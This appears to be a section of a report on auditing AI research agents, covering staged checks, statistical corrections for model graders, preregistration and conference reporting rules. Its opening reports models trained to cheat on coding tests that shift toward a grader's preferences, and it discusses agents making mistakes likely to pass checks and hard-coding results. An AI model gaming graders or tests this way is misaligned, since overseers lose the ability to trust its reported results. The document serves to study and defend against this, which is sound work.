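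To validate the method, the team trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The team also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained them. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

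The evidence that training increases this tendency comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The method also needed many adjustments before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

Højmark and colleagues didn't test research agents, but if a research agent had a similar tendency, the real error rates of its checks would be higher than the measured ones. Developers usually estimate f from ordinary mistakes, but an agent that aims to satisfy its grader may make mistakes that are more likely to pass. If f doubled from 10% to 20% in the earlier example, the share of passing results that are right would fall from one third to one fifth.

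## Combining checks in one audit

An agent that has learned to score well with one grader may still fail a re-run, a reference lookup or an expert's questions, so a thorough audit combines several checks. Checks that need few resources should come before those that need more. Some evidence exists only if the pipeline saves it during the research.

### Five steps and their costs

| Step | Faults it is there to catch | Main cost |
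|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim, metric and data split before the run | Claims and metrics chosen to suit the results | Planning time |
| 2. Collect code, seeds and traces | Unreported attempts, silent changes of method | Storage and packaging |
| 3. Run the mechanical checks | Invented or mistyped numbers, nonexistent references, failed tests | Seconds to compare files, up to the full computing cost for a re-run |
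| 4. Have a model read what remains | Unfair comparisons, overstated conclusions, methods that don't match the code | $66 per paper with PaperBench's grader |
| 5. Send disputed and high-stakes items to experts | Faults that only someone who knows the field would notice | About 12 hours and $1,200 per paper on PaperBench |

For the review-sorting paper, the agent first writes a short dated file. It records the claim (sorting by length raises accuracy on this shop's reviews), the metric (average accuracy over five runs), the 2,000 test reviews, and the number of passes through the data, which is the same for both classifiers. If the paper later reports the best run or makes a claim about all text classifiers, an auditor can point to the line it contradicts. The file is much less useful if the agent writes it after seeing the results.

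The traces from the second step would show whether the agent tried one ordering of the reviews or 40. *AutoResearchClaw* describes a system that collects such evidence as it works. The system stores every value its experiments produce in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. It also cuts the network connection during experiments so that programs can't download ready-made results. Even so, five of its 15 programs crashed in Google's audit because helper files were missing. An auditor should therefore test the package on a clean machine while the original files still exist.

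The mechanical checks also have a natural order. Before using any computing time, AutoResearchClaw searches the code for hard-coded results and for supposedly different conditions that run identical code. Reference lookups and provenance checks come next, and re-execution comes last. If a week-long training run would take too much computing time to repeat in full, the auditor can repeat one of its five seeds.

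In the fourth step, the model should get the logs and code as well as the paper, since adding them raised accuracy from 51% to 74% in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The experts then receive the items on which the checks disagree and the claims that other work will build on. They should also get a random sample of items that passed every check, to find errors the checks missed.

At PaperBench's prices, having experts grade 100 papers would cost $120,000. Having a model grade all 100 and experts grade 20 would cost $30,600.

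*AutoResearchClaw* offers some indirect support for using experts selectively. It compared seven levels of human involvement, from none to approval of every stage, on ten topics. The best papers came from involving people at a few important decisions, such as the choice of hypothesis and the experimental design. The support is indirect because the comparison measured the quality of the papers, not how many faults people caught.

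### Flagging an item when any check objects

The simplest way to combine checks is to flag a paper if any check flags it. Suppose each check catches 60% of faulty papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. At least one of k checks then flags a faulty paper with probability 1 − 0.4ᵏ and a sound one with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 10% of papers are faulty |
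|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Either of two | 84% | 19% | 33% |
| Any of five | 99% | 41% | 21% |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% | 80% |

Adding a check to an audit raises both recall and false positives, because each new check catches problems the others miss and adds false alarms of its own. Requiring two checks to agree before flagging a problem lowers both.

The gain in recall is much smaller if the checks miss the same faults. Suppose 30% of faults leave no sign in the material being checked. A check that catches 60% of all faults must catch 86% of the visible ones. A second check of the same kind raises total recall only to 69%, and further checks cannot raise it above 70%. The false-positive rate still rises to 19% with two checks and 41% with five. In Dong's study of data tables, the validator and the model together caught 112 of 140 faulty tables, but both missed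 every table with shuffled values.

A second check is most useful if it examines different evidence from the first. If a model has already read the paper, re-running the code will usually add more than having a second model read the same text.

### Correcting a grader's average

An auditor may want to know what share of a pipeline's papers is sound, rather than which ones. A model grader's pass rate is usually a biased answer, but a sample that experts have labelled can correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of sound papers that it passes, and specificity is the share of faulty papers that it rejects. (A pass counts as the positive result here, so specificity is what earlier sections call recall, and the false-positive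 rate is 1 − sensitivity.) The correction is

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With an observed pass rate of 70%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share of sound papers is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If 667 of 1,000 papers are sound, the grader passes 600 of them and 100 of the 333 faulty ones, for a total of 700, which matches the observed 70%.

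The correction is small in this example because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the same grader passed 40% of papers, the true rate would be only 17%. This grader overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. The correction applies only to the overall rate, so it doesn't show which 100 of the 700 passing papers are faulty.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If they come from 100 sound and 100 faulty papers, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 57% to 77%, which is 20 points wide. If the experts had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen papers and ignored the grader, the interval would have been only about 13 points wide. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% before this correction can do better than the experts' labels alone. None of the seven graders they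 tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

With very few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The labelled papers also have to resemble the papers under audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so correcting the human-human pairs required assuming that the same error rates applied to them.

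A wrong assumption of this kind can seriously mislead an auditor who is comparing two agents. Suppose half of each agent's papers are sound. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for agent A and 0.5 for agent B, whose faulty papers are more persuasive. It passes 60% of A's papers and 70% of B's. If the auditor uses A's error rates for both agents, the corrected rates are 50% and 67%, so the correction widens a false gap of 10 points to 17.

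The gap widens because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 in this example. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one grader's J on a set of biology questions was 0.09 for answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, so the better model appeared worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference.

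### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, which also works for scores on a scale. The grader scores every paper, experts score a random sample, and the estimate is

average grader score + average of (expert score − grader score) in the sample.

Suppose the grader passes 70% of 1,000 papers. In a random sample of 100 more papers, it passes 72 and the experts pass 68. The grader's pass rate in the sample is 4 points higher than the experts', so subtracting 4 points from 70% gives an estimated expert pass rate of 66%.

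This method requires no assumption about how the grader makes mistakes, because the sample measures their net effect directly. But the sample has to come from the papers under audit. If the auditor reuses labels from an earlier batch with a different share of sound papers, the estimate can be biased, as Lee and colleagues show. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works after such a change if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

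A good grader reduces the number of expert labels needed because its differences from the experts vary less than the experts' scores do. A poor one can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore weights the grader by how well it predicts the labels. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the experts' average. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows the weighted version is more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass/fail verdicts.

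### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the largest possible saving. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's and the experts' pass/fail verdicts, each expert label can be worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels without the grader, however many papers the grader reads. Their main result concerns a grader that is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at best halve the number of labels.

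For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader misjudges 100 answers. In the best case, the grader rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels are worth at most 180. If the grader's mistakes are split equally between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, ρ² falls to 0.20, and 100 labels are worth at most 125.

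The limit also applies when most of a pipeline's papers are faulty, because swapping "pass" and "fail" doesn't change ρ². If 90% of papers are faulty and the grader agrees with experts on no more than 90% of all papers, using it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

The savings are often smaller in practice. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found a savings factor above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a chatbot benchmark, the factor was always below two. Letting a grader give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the savings somewhat.

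Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than doing the work. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to four. A grader that can run code might achieve this when it checks whether a program follows its description. This seems less likely for questions such as whether an experiment was well designed, where the grader may need the same understanding as the author.

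The correction is needed even when a grader agrees closely with experts. With 90% agreement, a grader's average can still be 10 points too high for one agent and 10 points too low for another. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on uncorrected grader scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that less noise in the scores makes a small bias towards one system easier to mistake for a real difference.

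Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, 100 labels would be worth at most 167 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and at most 125 when it is 0.2. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics if there are fewer than 15 expert labels.

### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. The practice became common in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

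*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes extending preregistration to experiments in which AI agents are the participants. Such experiments differ from research that agents carry out, but in both, someone can easily try many versions and report only one. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether irrelevant numbers influence language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models appeared to show a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias.

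Vaccaro's template covers the exact model versions and prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. If a model grades the responses, the plan also includes its version and prompt. Researchers have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. A staged version lets later choices depend on early results if the plan contains the decision rule, such as switching to harder questions when accuracy exceeds 90%. This version would suit research agents, which constantly revise their experiments.

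A researcher could run the whole study first and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that the required history of pilot tests makes this riskier, because a false history leaves a record that others can check. For a research agent, an auditor could compare the plan's date with the execution traces, if the pipeline records every run and the agent can't edit the record.

Preregistered studies in the social sciences report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This fits the idea that preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

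### Reporting rules at conferences

Vaccaro's template and the reporting checklist from Ding and colleagues are both proposals. The checklist links each disclosure to the fault it helps detect and states the minimum acceptable evidence. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to go further and audit the logs and code they receive.

Some conferences already have rules, but these differ in how much anyone inspects:

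- Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors, had an AI agent audit the submitted code. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the audit result and grades AI involvement at four stages of research. Trehan and Chopra, whose paper passed the audit, rated AI's share at 95% or more for design, execution and writing.
- AGILE, a conference on geographic information science, requires every full and short paper to have a section on its data and software. It can reject a paper without review if the section is missing. Reviewers also try to reproduce results, and they publish a report when they succeed at least partly.
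- IJCAI, a general AI conference, has published reproducibility ratings for 2026 along with a checklist that authors don't have to submit. A paper can avoid the lowest rating without releasing its code if it describes the key details well enough.
- NeurIPS (2026) requires papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written. This limits AI's role in the writing but doesn't test whether the claims are right.

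AGILE's rule covers the data, software and computing infrastructure behind the published result. That is enough for a re-run, but it wouldn't reveal 39 discarded ways of sorting reviews.

### Cost, confidentiality and inspection

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, doubted the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions until one works. Meta-analyses, which combine existing studies, are also easy to redo, and registries for them are now widely accepted. Planning still takes time, and a fixed plan can commit researchers to an analysis that they later consider inferior. Vaccaro would let them depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

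Logs and code may also contain patient data, trade secrets or unpublished ideas. AGILE lets researchers withhold such files if they state a reason. A stricter arrangement would be to publish only a hash of the files and show the files themselves to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the files since the hash was published, but readers would have to trust the auditor's account of their contents.

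It is harder to answer the objection that disclosure achieves little without inspection. Reviewers work to deadlines and rarely run the code they receive. Vaccaro argues that preregistration shifts some of the work to the researchers, who know what they tried. AGILE's reproduction reports and the code audits at Agents4Science do involve inspection. AI agents make errors when they audit, but a conference could estimate the error rates by having experts repeat a sample of the audits.

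Inspecting a random sample of papers would also use far fewer resources than inspecting all of them. If a conference re-ran a random 10% of its papers, someone who submitted ten machine-written papers would have a 65% chance of having at least one re-run.
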